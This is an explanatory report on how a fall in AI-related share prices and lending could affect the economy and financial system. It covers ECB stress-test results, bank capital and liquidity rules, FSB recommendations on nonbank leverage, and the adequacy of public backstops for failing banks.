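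If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned $740 billion of capital spending by a quarter, they would spend $185 billion less, about 0.16% of world output. Builders and chipmakers would also cut jobs and orders, adding to the loss, which would fall mainly on a few places, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Growth could also slow without any cut. AI investment adds to growth when companies spend more than they did the year before, so that boost would disappear if they kept spending $740 billion a year.

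A fall in AI shares could hurt Britain even though it builds few of the chips. The Bank of England estimates that a hypothetical fall that spread through the stock market could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The Bank considers British households, companies and banks resilient overall, so its estimate describes how the economy could suffer badly without a banking collapse.

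Governments and central banks may be less able to help than in 2000. Andersson and colleagues point out that there is much less room to cut interest rates or increase public spending. Inflation and public debt are high, and the major central banks have been raising rates. Government bonds might not be as safe for investors as usual either. The Bank of England warned that some hopes for growth now depend on AI making workers more productive. If investors lost that hope, they might also worry that governments couldn't afford their debts.

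### How a US fall would reach Europe

Andersson and colleagues traced who in the euro area owns shares in the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Most of the money is in investment funds, and households have about €440 billion in US technology shares. Many may not realise how much they have, because they bought cheap funds that track global indices. Fortune reports that US shares make up about 64% of one widely used global index. A 30% fall in US technology shares would cost these households about €130 billion. That averages less than €400 for each person in the euro area, but people who save through index funds would lose far more.

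Funds could spread the losses. When investors withdraw money after a fall, a fund first sells whatever is easy to sell. If withdrawals continue, it has to sell assets that few people want to buy, at low prices. That reduces the value of the remaining investors' holdings, which gives more of them a reason to leave. The danger is greater for funds that hold risky bonds or loans than for one that holds only Nvidia and Microsoft shares, which it can sell within seconds. Selling by an index fund still pushes down share prices, but it doesn't leave the remaining investors with assets that are hard to sell.

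European shares would probably fall as well, because European and US share prices have usually moved together. Andersson and colleagues do not find a bubble in Europe itself, where older industries dominate the stock markets and shares cost much less relative to profits than in the United States. A US crash could also make European companies more cautious about hiring and lenders more cautious about lending.

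Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem*, argue that other countries might lose more than the United States. After a crash, they reason, Americans would still have the data centres, while the rest of the world would have taken losses without gaining that infrastructure. But they don't estimate either side's losses, and American savers, workers and lenders are also heavily involved in the boom. Europe's smaller technology sector limits both its later benefits and its immediate losses.

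### What the ECB's stress exercise found

*Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how the ECB carried out its May exercise on private credit. The exercise added up the losses of euro area banks, insurers and pension funds in three steps, to show how much came from the loans themselves and how much from the market's reaction.

| Step | What happens | Assumptions |
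|---|---|---|
| Private credit | Borrowers default on private loans | 10% default and lenders lose half of what those borrowers owe; for software companies, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
| Other risky debt | Software companies also default on leveraged loans and high-yield bonds | 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
| Market reaction | Investors sell shares and withdraw from bond and private credit funds | Shares fall 30% and high-yield bonds lose 25% |

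Leveraged loans are loans that banks arrange for companies with a lot of debt and then sell to investors.

The assumptions imply a loss of 5% on ordinary private loans (10% × 50%) and 24% on loans to software companies (30% × 80%). Euro area insurers had about €211 billion in private credit. Their direct loss would be between about €11 billion, if none of it was lent to software companies, and €51 billion, if all of it was. That is 0.1% to 0.6% of their total assets. Pension funds had only €52 billion in private credit.

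Banks lost no more than 1.3% of their equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, even after all three steps. They had lent €62.5 billion to the private credit business, whose funds have to repay banks first. Insurers had the largest losses in euros, and pension funds had the largest relative to their total assets. The market reaction caused most of the losses because insurers and pension funds own so many shares.

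Cera and colleagues expect most insurers and pension funds to survive such losses. These institutions invest for decades, and their savers, unlike bank depositors, cannot all demand their money at once. In some insurance products the customers, not the insurer, bear the investment losses. Individual firms may fare worse than the average, because a few large banks and insurers hold most of the private credit.

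The exercise was not designed to simulate an AI crash. Its software companies default because AI has become good enough to threaten their business, whereas share prices may fall because AI has earned less than investors hoped. The 30% drop in shares is relevant in both cases. But Cera and colleagues kept the prices of investment-grade bonds constant, and hyperscalers have issued a large amount of these bonds this year. If AI companies struggled to repay, insurers and pension funds could lose money on bonds that the exercise treated as safe.

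Since the start of 2026, investors in private credit have asked US business development companies to return large amounts of money, partly because of worries about loans to software firms. Some of these funds paid in full, while others limited withdrawals, as their contracts allow. A limit means a fund does not have to sell its loans in a hurry, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead, such as shares.

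### More like 2000 or 2008?

In March 2026 the economist Martin Neil Baily and Lenny Mendonca, a former adviser to California's governor, argued that an AI crash would hurt investors without causing a financial crisis. Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers during the dotcom boom. The Nasdaq fell 77% after March 2000, but investors had funded most of the boom by buying shares. Those investors lost their money, but banks stayed solvent and did not need government rescues.

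In 2008 losses spread because banks had turned risky mortgages into securities, sold them around the world and used them as collateral for more loans. When house prices fell, banks found they held worthless securities, and lending froze. Baily and Mendonca thought the AI boom was closer to the dot-com bubble of 2000, because the large technology companies were using their own money and nobody was packaging data centres into securities for pension funds.

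That description was already too optimistic in March, since Meta and others had begun to finance data centres through special purpose vehicles. Borrowing has since grown quickly. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Investors are borrowing too. "The leverage on both sides is very worrisome", the IMF's Tobias Adrian said in ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. Baily and Mendonca had named heavy borrowing against AI assets as the one thing that could change their analysis.

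Historical evidence strongly supports their distinction between the two crashes. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They then compared bubbles with and without rapid growth in lending.

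Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found that bubbles accompanied by a lending boom were more likely to end in a financial crisis and tended to be followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Credit-financed housing bubbles were the most dangerous, while share bubbles without a lending boom did much less harm. A fall in prices does more damage when people have borrowed to buy. A shareholder whose $100 of shares falls to $50 is poorer but owes nothing. A homeowner with a $90 mortgage on a house that has fallen from $100 to $80 still owes $90, and may cut spending for years to repay it. If the homeowner defaults, the bank loses money and may lend less to everyone else.

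The study's credit data cover bank lending, but much of the money for AI comes from bonds and private credit funds. The study therefore doesn't measure how much damage a bubble does when mostly nonbanks have financed it. This kind of financing makes a run less likely, since a bondholder cannot demand early repayment just because others are nervous. Insurers and pension funds may absorb losses better than banks do, as the ECB's exercise suggests, but hedge funds that borrow from banks may not.

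Private credit is also smaller relative to the economy than subprime mortgages were in 2006. Cera and colleagues put the US private credit market at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7% of GDP, against $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006, or 10.9%. Most private credit funds borrow little and have long-term funding. Cera and colleagues cite estimates that private credit might provide up to 30%, or $900 billion, of the $3 trillion that AI data centres are expected to need. Even if US funds lent all $900 billion on top of their existing loans, the total would be just under 8% of 2024 GDP.

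The evidence therefore favours Baily and Mendonca's conclusion about banks more than their reasons for it. AI companies now borrow heavily, but their debt is not mainly household mortgages or short-term loans from fragile banks. A crash could still cause a recession, and some people who borrowed to buy shares would lose everything they put in, as some Korean investors did in July.

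## Whether the safeguards would hold

The strongest safeguards against an AI crash protect banks, which would probably not take the first losses. Hedge funds, private lenders and other nonbanks are more exposed, and the rules for them are looser and less complete. If their losses threatened the rest of the financial system, governments and central banks might have to intervene, but many countries have not arranged how they would pay for a large rescue.

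### Capital and cash at banks

A bank needs capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. It also needs liquidity, which is cash or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to pay people who want their money back. A bank can run out of one and still have plenty of the other.

Regulators set capital requirements as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a risky company loan needs more capital behind it than a safe government bond. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital has a ratio of 12%. It could lose $120 billion before its depositors and lenders lost anything, though supervisors would intervene long before that.

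The largest banks need extra capital because their failure could bring down others. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the FSB's list of these banks from 25 November. The list has 29 names, the same as a year earlier, and each bank must hold extra capital equal to between 1% and 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. JPMorgan Chase has the highest requirement, an extra $25 billion for every $1 trillion of those assets. Regulators keep a 3.5% category empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

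These banks must also issue bonds that the authorities can write off or convert into shares if a bank is close to failing, which is known as a bail-in. If the bank in the example lost all its capital but had issued $100 billion of such bonds, the authorities could make the bondholders its new owners, and it would have $100 billion of capital again without taxpayers' money. The bondholders would bear the loss, and they could include the same insurers and funds that had lent to AI companies.

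Supervisors use stress tests to check whether banks have enough capital. They describe an imaginary recession, with falls in share and house prices, and estimate what each bank would lose and earn during it. If the bank above lost $70 billion on loans and trading and earned $30 billion from its ordinary business, its capital would fall to $80 billion, or 8% of risk-weighted assets. It would pass if the minimum were 7%.

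Passing a stress test is reassuring only about events that resemble the test's scenario. A test with a 30% fall in share prices wouldn't show how banks would cope with a 60% fall, and a test that looks at each bank separately can miss the effects of forced selling by funds. The ECB's private credit exercise did include a market reaction, and euro area banks' simulated losses were still small.

Liquidity rules deal with a different danger, that depositors and lenders all want their money at once. The main measure is the liquidity coverage ratio:

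Liquidity coverage ratio = assets the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The Swiss bank UBS reported an average liquidity coverage ratio of 178.7% and $324.3 billion of high-quality liquid assets for the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators’ Power to Intervene* (2026). Those figures imply expected outflows of about $181 billion over a month, which UBS could pay and still have over $140 billion left.

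The ratio depends on a guess about how fast customers will withdraw their money. In 2023 customers of Credit Suisse, another Swiss bank, withdrew theirs so quickly that even emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank fell short. The Swiss government found that one reason was a lack of collateral ready to pledge. Central banks lend against assets such as bonds and mortgages, but a bank has to show that it can legally transfer them, which is hard to arrange over a weekend.

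Schindler's view that banks have "largely proven pretty resilient" since 2008 is fair, though Credit Suisse was the main exception among the largest. Losses on AI lending would have to be very large to use up a well-run bank's capital. A rumour about which banks had lent to a failed developer could still start a run, even if the losses turned out to be small.

### Why nonbanks have different rules

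In a speech that the FSB published in July 2025, Andrew Bailey explained that the authorities deliberately moved some riskier activities out of banks after 2008 because losses there could endanger deposits. Investment funds' assets grew from about $21 trillion in 2008 to $52 trillion in 2023. Dominique Laboureix, who chairs the EU's Single Resolution Board, says in the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* that regulators built a moat around banks and the risk moved elsewhere.

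The nonbank sector held about $257 trillion in assets in 2024, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board*. XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026) reports that the sector grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks, and made up 51% of the world's financial assets. These totals are a poor measure of danger because they include pension funds and insurers that borrow little.

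Schindler made the same point in a January 2026 speech at New York University, *Sense and Sensibility in nonbank regulation* (FSB, 2026). Asked whether nonbanks should follow the same rules as banks, his answer is "both yes and no". He says that well-managed pension funds and insurers may pose little risk to the system, while hedge funds that borrow heavily in important markets may pose a lot.

The case for regulating banks and share funds differently starts with what they promise. A bank promises depositors that they can withdraw the full amount at any time, so it needs capital to keep that promise when its loans go bad. An ordinary share fund doesn't promise to return the full amount, so if the shares it holds fall 20%, its investors bear the loss.

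Some nonbanks make promises similar to a bank's. Money market funds, which people and companies use as a substitute for bank deposits, offer daily withdrawals and a stable value. In March 2020, investors withdrew between 11% and 25% of the money in funds that did not invest mainly in government debt, depending on the fund's type and currency, and central banks had to intervene.

Schindler also uses such interventions to argue for bank-like rules. Banks accept strict supervision partly because they can borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Some countries have set up, or are considering, similar lending for nonbanks. If nonbanks can expect the same help without the same rules, they have a reason to take more risk, because they keep the profits while the central bank limits their losses.

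The clearest precedent for trouble with AI shares is Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in March 2021. It had used derivatives to build large positions in a few shares. When it defaulted, its banks rushed to sell the shares, and several lost heavily. In the FSB speech *What’s past is prologue* (October 2025), Schindler says the collapse raised doubts about how well banks managed such risks and how much Archegos and its lenders disclosed to each other.

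Suppose a fund makes the same bet through four banks, each of which finances $2 billion of shares in one chipmaker. A bank that doesn't know about the other three may reasonably plan to sell its $2 billion if the fund gets into trouble. But together the banks would try to sell $8 billion, and the price would fall much further than any of them had expected. Their collateral might then not cover their loans, even though each bank had managed its own loan sensibly.

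### What the FSB asked for in July 2025

The FSB's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) contains nine recommendations to FSB members. They cover nonbanks that take on leverage through borrowing or derivatives, and the banks that finance them.

| Recommendations | What national authorities should do |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Monitor the risks from nonbanks' leverage, work on missing data and consider whether the public needs more information |
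| 4–5 | Act on the risks they find in core markets, choosing measures that fit those risks |
| 6–7 | Make banks follow the 2024 international guidelines on lending to risky clients, and review what those clients tell their lenders |
| 8 | Look for similar kinds of borrowing that face different rules, and decide whether to close the gap |
| 9 | Cooperate with other countries before and during a crisis |

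Authorities can, for example, set a minimum "haircut" on loans secured with government bonds. If a lender advances $98 against $100 of bonds, the haircut is 2%. A fund borrowing on those terms needs $2 of its own money for each $100 of bonds, so it can reach leverage of 50. A 5% haircut would limit leverage to 20. Schindler said that some of these loans have no haircut at all, in which case the loan itself puts no limit on leverage.

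Another option is a direct or indirect limit on a particular type of fund. Schindler's example is the buffer now required of funds that help British pension schemes match their future payments. These funds hold government bonds with borrowed money. When bond yields jumped in September 2022, the bonds lost value and the funds had to find cash quickly. They sold bonds, which pushed yields up further, until the Bank of England intervened.

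Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own money and holds £300 million of long-term bonds, which lose 15% of their value for each percentage-point rise in yields. A rise of about 2.2 points would wipe out the fund's own money. If regulators required the fund to survive a three-point rise, it could hold only about £222 million of bonds. It would then earn less in ordinary years but be less likely to need rescuing.

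Limits on hedge funds' borrowing could also raise governments' interest bills just when they have a lot to borrow, because the funds have become important buyers of government debt. In July 2025 Bailey said hedge funds accounted for about 40% of the value of Canadian government bond auctions. The FSB accepts that some leverage helps markets work, and it asks authorities to weigh the side effects of each measure.

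The recommendations only partly address the risks of an AI crash. They focus on core financial markets, with government bonds as the FSB's main example, and on links between leveraged nonbanks and the largest banks. Better rules for bank lending could help prevent a collapse like that of Archegos in AI shares. But the recommendations would do little about households that borrow to buy Nvidia shares or developers that borrow to build data centres. South Korea had to write its own rules for leveraged funds in July, after investors had lost heavily.

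### How far authorities have got

The FSB cannot compel its members to adopt any of this, and it left them a lot of choice. MFA, a trade association for hedge funds and other investment firms, welcomed that. In *FSB long awaited leverage report includes a menu of policy considerations*, it stresses that the recommendations are non-binding and objects to "one-size-fits-all" rules. Flexibility makes sense for such a varied sector, but it also lets a country consider the options, adopt very few of them and still say it has followed the recommendations.

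Three months after publication, Schindler said authorities were considering the recommendations and some were already taking concrete steps. The FSB reported that in November 2025 its plenary supported further work to promote them, including work with the industry on what nonbanks disclose.

Ireland's central bank has already introduced measures against excessive leverage in property funds and in the type of pension-related fund that ran into trouble in 2022, according to The Legal 500's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026). In November 2026 its deputy governor, Vasileios Madouros, called for better frameworks for identifying and addressing weaknesses at nonbanks across Europe. He wanted authorities to test whether whole markets could keep providing finance under stress, which would address the weakness of testing each firm by itself.

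Earlier reforms suggest that adoption will be slow. The FSB issued recommendations on money market funds in 2021, and four years later Schindler still described progress as uneven. At that pace, countries would still differ widely on leverage in 2029. According to Investment Executive's *Reform laggards leave markets at risk*, an FSB review in October 2025 found that members had not fully and consistently carried out even the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, including the international bank capital rules known as Basel III.

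Six months before his Politico interview, Schindler asked whether the authorities had the tools to deal with a shock to private credit that spread elsewhere (Gerace and Roux, 2026, *Regulators could struggle to cope with non-bank shock, FSB's top official warns*). His first answer was that countries should implement the recommendations they already have.

### What supervisors cannot see

Rules on leverage are hard to enforce if supervisors don't know how much there is. Bailey said in 2025 that they lack timely data on how much nonbanks borrow, how concentrated their positions are and how many of them have made the same trade. A fund may be registered in one country, be managed from another and borrow in a third, so each authority sees only part of its business.

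The Bank of England has collected data on hedge funds' secured borrowing since 2016, and in 2025 it could tell that seven funds accounted for 90% of the net total. Such data lets a supervisor call the funds' managers before a crisis, when it might otherwise not learn their names until the funds started selling.

The FSB set up its Nonbank Data Task Force to fill such gaps, with Bailey as chair. The task force began with a test case on leveraged trading in government bonds, then narrowed this to hedge funds. When the FSB announced the work, it said the task force planned to report by mid-2026 and then decide whether to look at other areas. At their June meeting, members discussed public disclosure and cooperation with offshore financial centres, according to the FSB.

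Starting with government bonds is sensible, since they matter to everyone and a task force that tried to map the whole sector might never finish. But this leaves AI largely for later, because positions in AI shares matter to the test case mainly when the hedge funds holding them also trade government bonds. The FSB examined private credit separately, and in December 2025 it found severe gaps in the data there too. Supervisors may therefore have to judge the AI boom's private loans from samples and estimates while the lending is still growing.

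### When a failing bank needs public money

A backstop is public money or central bank lending arranged in advance for use when private funding fails. The FSB's *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026) set out to examine backstops for large failing banks, including whether they were temporary, came only as a last resort and protected taxpayers from losses.

A bank may need a backstop even after a successful bail-in. Suppose the authorities have turned its bonds into shares over a weekend, and it has plenty of capital on Monday. Depositors have just read that it failed, and many want to withdraw their money. The bank can sell some assets and borrow from the central bank against others. If that doesn't raise enough cash, the government guarantees or provides a loan, which the bank repays once customers trust it again. Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı* makes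 the same distinction between money that covers losses and cash that keeps payments going.

The FSB published its findings on 9 October 2026. Its summary in FSB's *Press Releases* says that few jurisdictions have a backstop, arranged in advance, that could credibly meet the needs of large banks. Fewer than half had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala lists the ratings of all 19 jurisdictions:

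| Rating | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Hong Kong, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Largely compliant | Canada, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea |
| Materially non-compliant | Australia, Brazil, China, European Union, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Non-compliant | Argentina, India |

The EU's bank crisis fund got a low rating partly because it is small. Colliander (2026), in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, reports that the banking union's fund has €81 billion, while Nordea, a single Helsinki-based bank, is nine times as large. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, is supposed to lend up to €68 billion more, but Italy has not ratified the agreement. Even with that credit line, the total would be only about a fifth of Nordea's size.

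A backstop doesn't have to match a bank's entire balance sheet, because customers rarely all leave and the central bank can lend too. Credit Suisse is a better guide to how large a backstop may need to be. The Swiss National Bank provided it with 168 billion Swiss francs (more than €149 billion at the time) in emergency loans and facilities. Switzerland improvised part of that support, and a permanent framework is still before its parliament.

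Argentina's central bank disputed its rating, arguing that the country's banks have more capital than the international average and meet liquidity standards. That may make a failure less likely, but the review was about what would happen after one. Dünya notes that even full compliance applies only to this one funding mechanism and does not show that a country's banks are sound overall.

The ratings are less alarming for an AI crash than the headline finding implies. The United States, where the boom is centred, has one of the four compliant backstops, and euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI companies. Europe's weak backstop would matter more if a crash caused a deep recession and ordinary borrowers stopped repaying their loans.

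The FSB recommended that authorities decide in advance what temporary funding they could offer, give it a clear legal basis and make sure they can recover any losses. Wood questioned Schindler about these "holes in the post-Lehman safety net" in an interview published on 19 November. Most of the fixes need legislation, so countries that start now may still be unprepared if AI shares crash next year.

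### Rescuers who already owe a lot

A government can promise a bank unlimited support only if investors believe the government can borrow the money. In June the FSB's members said public debt was high, deficits were large and government debt was coming due sooner. Bond yields and inflation had both risen after the conflict in the Middle East began.

The sooner a government's debt falls due, the sooner higher interest rates raise its interest bill. Suppose a government owes 100% of a year's national output and yields rise by two percentage points. In the first year, its interest bill rises by 0.25% of output if an eighth of its debt falls due each year, and by 0.5% if a quarter does. A bank rescue would add to this expense in a year when a recession was already reducing tax revenue.

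Leveraged hedge funds could make this worse if losses on AI shares forced them to sell government bonds, because yields would rise just as the government needed to borrow. Members said in June that increased leveraged trading had left government bond markets especially vulnerable to shocks.

The problem for central banks is that they lack room to cut interest rates, as the ECB economists pointed out. When inflation is high, they can provide emergency support more easily than they can keep rates low for a long period. In September 2022, with British inflation close to 10%, the Bank of England still bought government bonds for a few weeks to stop forced selling by pension-related funds. It could do so because the purchases were brief and aimed at one market. A central bank could probably contain a similar panic today, but it would find it harder to revive spending and investment for years after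 an AI crash.

Over time, repeated support also gives investors less reason to keep cash for the next panic, because they come to expect help. For this reason, the FSB wants its leverage recommendations to "reduce the need for extraordinary central bank interventions".

### Whether to loosen the rules now

The FSB urges its members to finish the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but many are also trying to simplify their rules. In June the FSB found that this "modernisation" was widespread and covered both the rules and how supervisors apply them. Later in 2026, during the US presidency of the G20, it consulted on eight principles for such changes. Members say they want rules that suit a changing financial system and support economic growth without reducing resilience.

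There are good reasons to simplify regulation. Banks and supervisors have limited staff, and duplicate reports take up time they could spend on new risks such as AI lending. Strict bank rules can also push loans to nonbanks, where supervisors see less of them. When the FSB consulted on nonbank leverage, investment firms similarly warned that broad rules could drive money out of regulated funds and into riskier channels. Schindler called firms' points valid but said the authorities had to balance them against the danger to the whole system.

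US regulators have already taken a lighter approach to the plans that large banks must write for their own failure. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found no new shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest banks, though in every earlier round they had found a shortcoming in at least one bank's plan. They also gave much less detailed instructions for the next plans, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*.

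This might mean that the banks have improved. Four of them had fixed earlier problems with their derivatives, and banks had shown in exercises that they could raise cash by selling assets faster and using backup funding. But supervisors also had fewer resources, so a clean report is harder to interpret. Plans to sell assets quickly would also work less well in a market-wide panic, when all eight banks would be looking for buyers at once.

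Switzerland, by contrast, is moving to tighten its rules after the collapse of Credit Suisse. Its government wants large banks to prepare a minimum amount of collateral for emergency loans and the regulator to be able to intervene earlier. A parliamentary committee has also backed a rule that would make UBS hold top-quality capital against 90% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries. UBS supports preparing collateral but opposes having to hold larger liquid reserves. It wants clearer grounds for intervention and says changes should be "targeted, internationally aligned and proportionate".

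UBS's objections are partly reasonable, because a regulator with vague powers can act arbitrarily. But UBS would also pay for the extra safety, while much of the benefit would go to other people. If UBS failed, Swiss taxpayers and businesses could lose far more than its shareholders had saved.

Bailey argues that there is "no trade-off between financial stability and growth", since lasting growth needs a financial system that can survive shocks. Ramsden, a Bank of England deputy governor, says in *The evolution of the Bank’s approach to resolution* that authorities must weigh how much resilience to require in normal times against what a crisis would cost later. That is easier to apply to a particular rule than Bailey's claim. Ramsden thinks Britain and other countries required too little resilience before 2008.

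If regulators let the bank with $120 billion of capital lower its ratio from 12% to 11%, it could have about $1.09 trillion of risk-weighted assets instead of $1 trillion. Some of the extra $91 billion might pay for useful homes and factories, and some for data centres. Either way, the same capital would have to cover losses on more loans.

The extra lending would come during a boom, when AI companies can already borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, and protection would still be thinner if the boom ended. Cutting paperwork doesn't carry the same risk unless the paperwork contains information that supervisors need. Madouros similarly says that simplification should not stop rules from adapting to new dangers.

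### Rescuing technology companies

The backstops the FSB reviewed are for banks, so a government would have to decide separately whether to help a large AI developer or data-centre company that could not pay its debts. The usual argument for rescuing a bank is that its failure can stop payments and spread panic to other banks within days. Most technology companies don't hold people's deposits, so that argument applies to them only if their failure would bring down important lenders. In that case, supporting the lenders directly would probably cost less.

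Expecting a rescue can do harm even if the rescue never happens. Suppose lenders think a data-centre company has a 10% chance of defaulting in a given year and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about five percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they think the government would repay them in half of such defaults, they need only 2.5 points. The company can then afford to build data centres that would not be worth building at the full cost of borrowing, and taxpayers carry part of the risk without receiving any of the interest.

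A stronger argument for intervention is that hospitals, banks and public services may come to depend on a company's computing. They would need the service to continue, but that doesn't require saving the company's shareholders or lenders. Laboureix says an advantage of plans for failing banks is that they concentrate on critical functions and services. A government could apply the same idea to a bankrupt cloud company by lending it enough to keep its data centres running until a new owner took over, and ensuring that this loan was repaid before the old debts.
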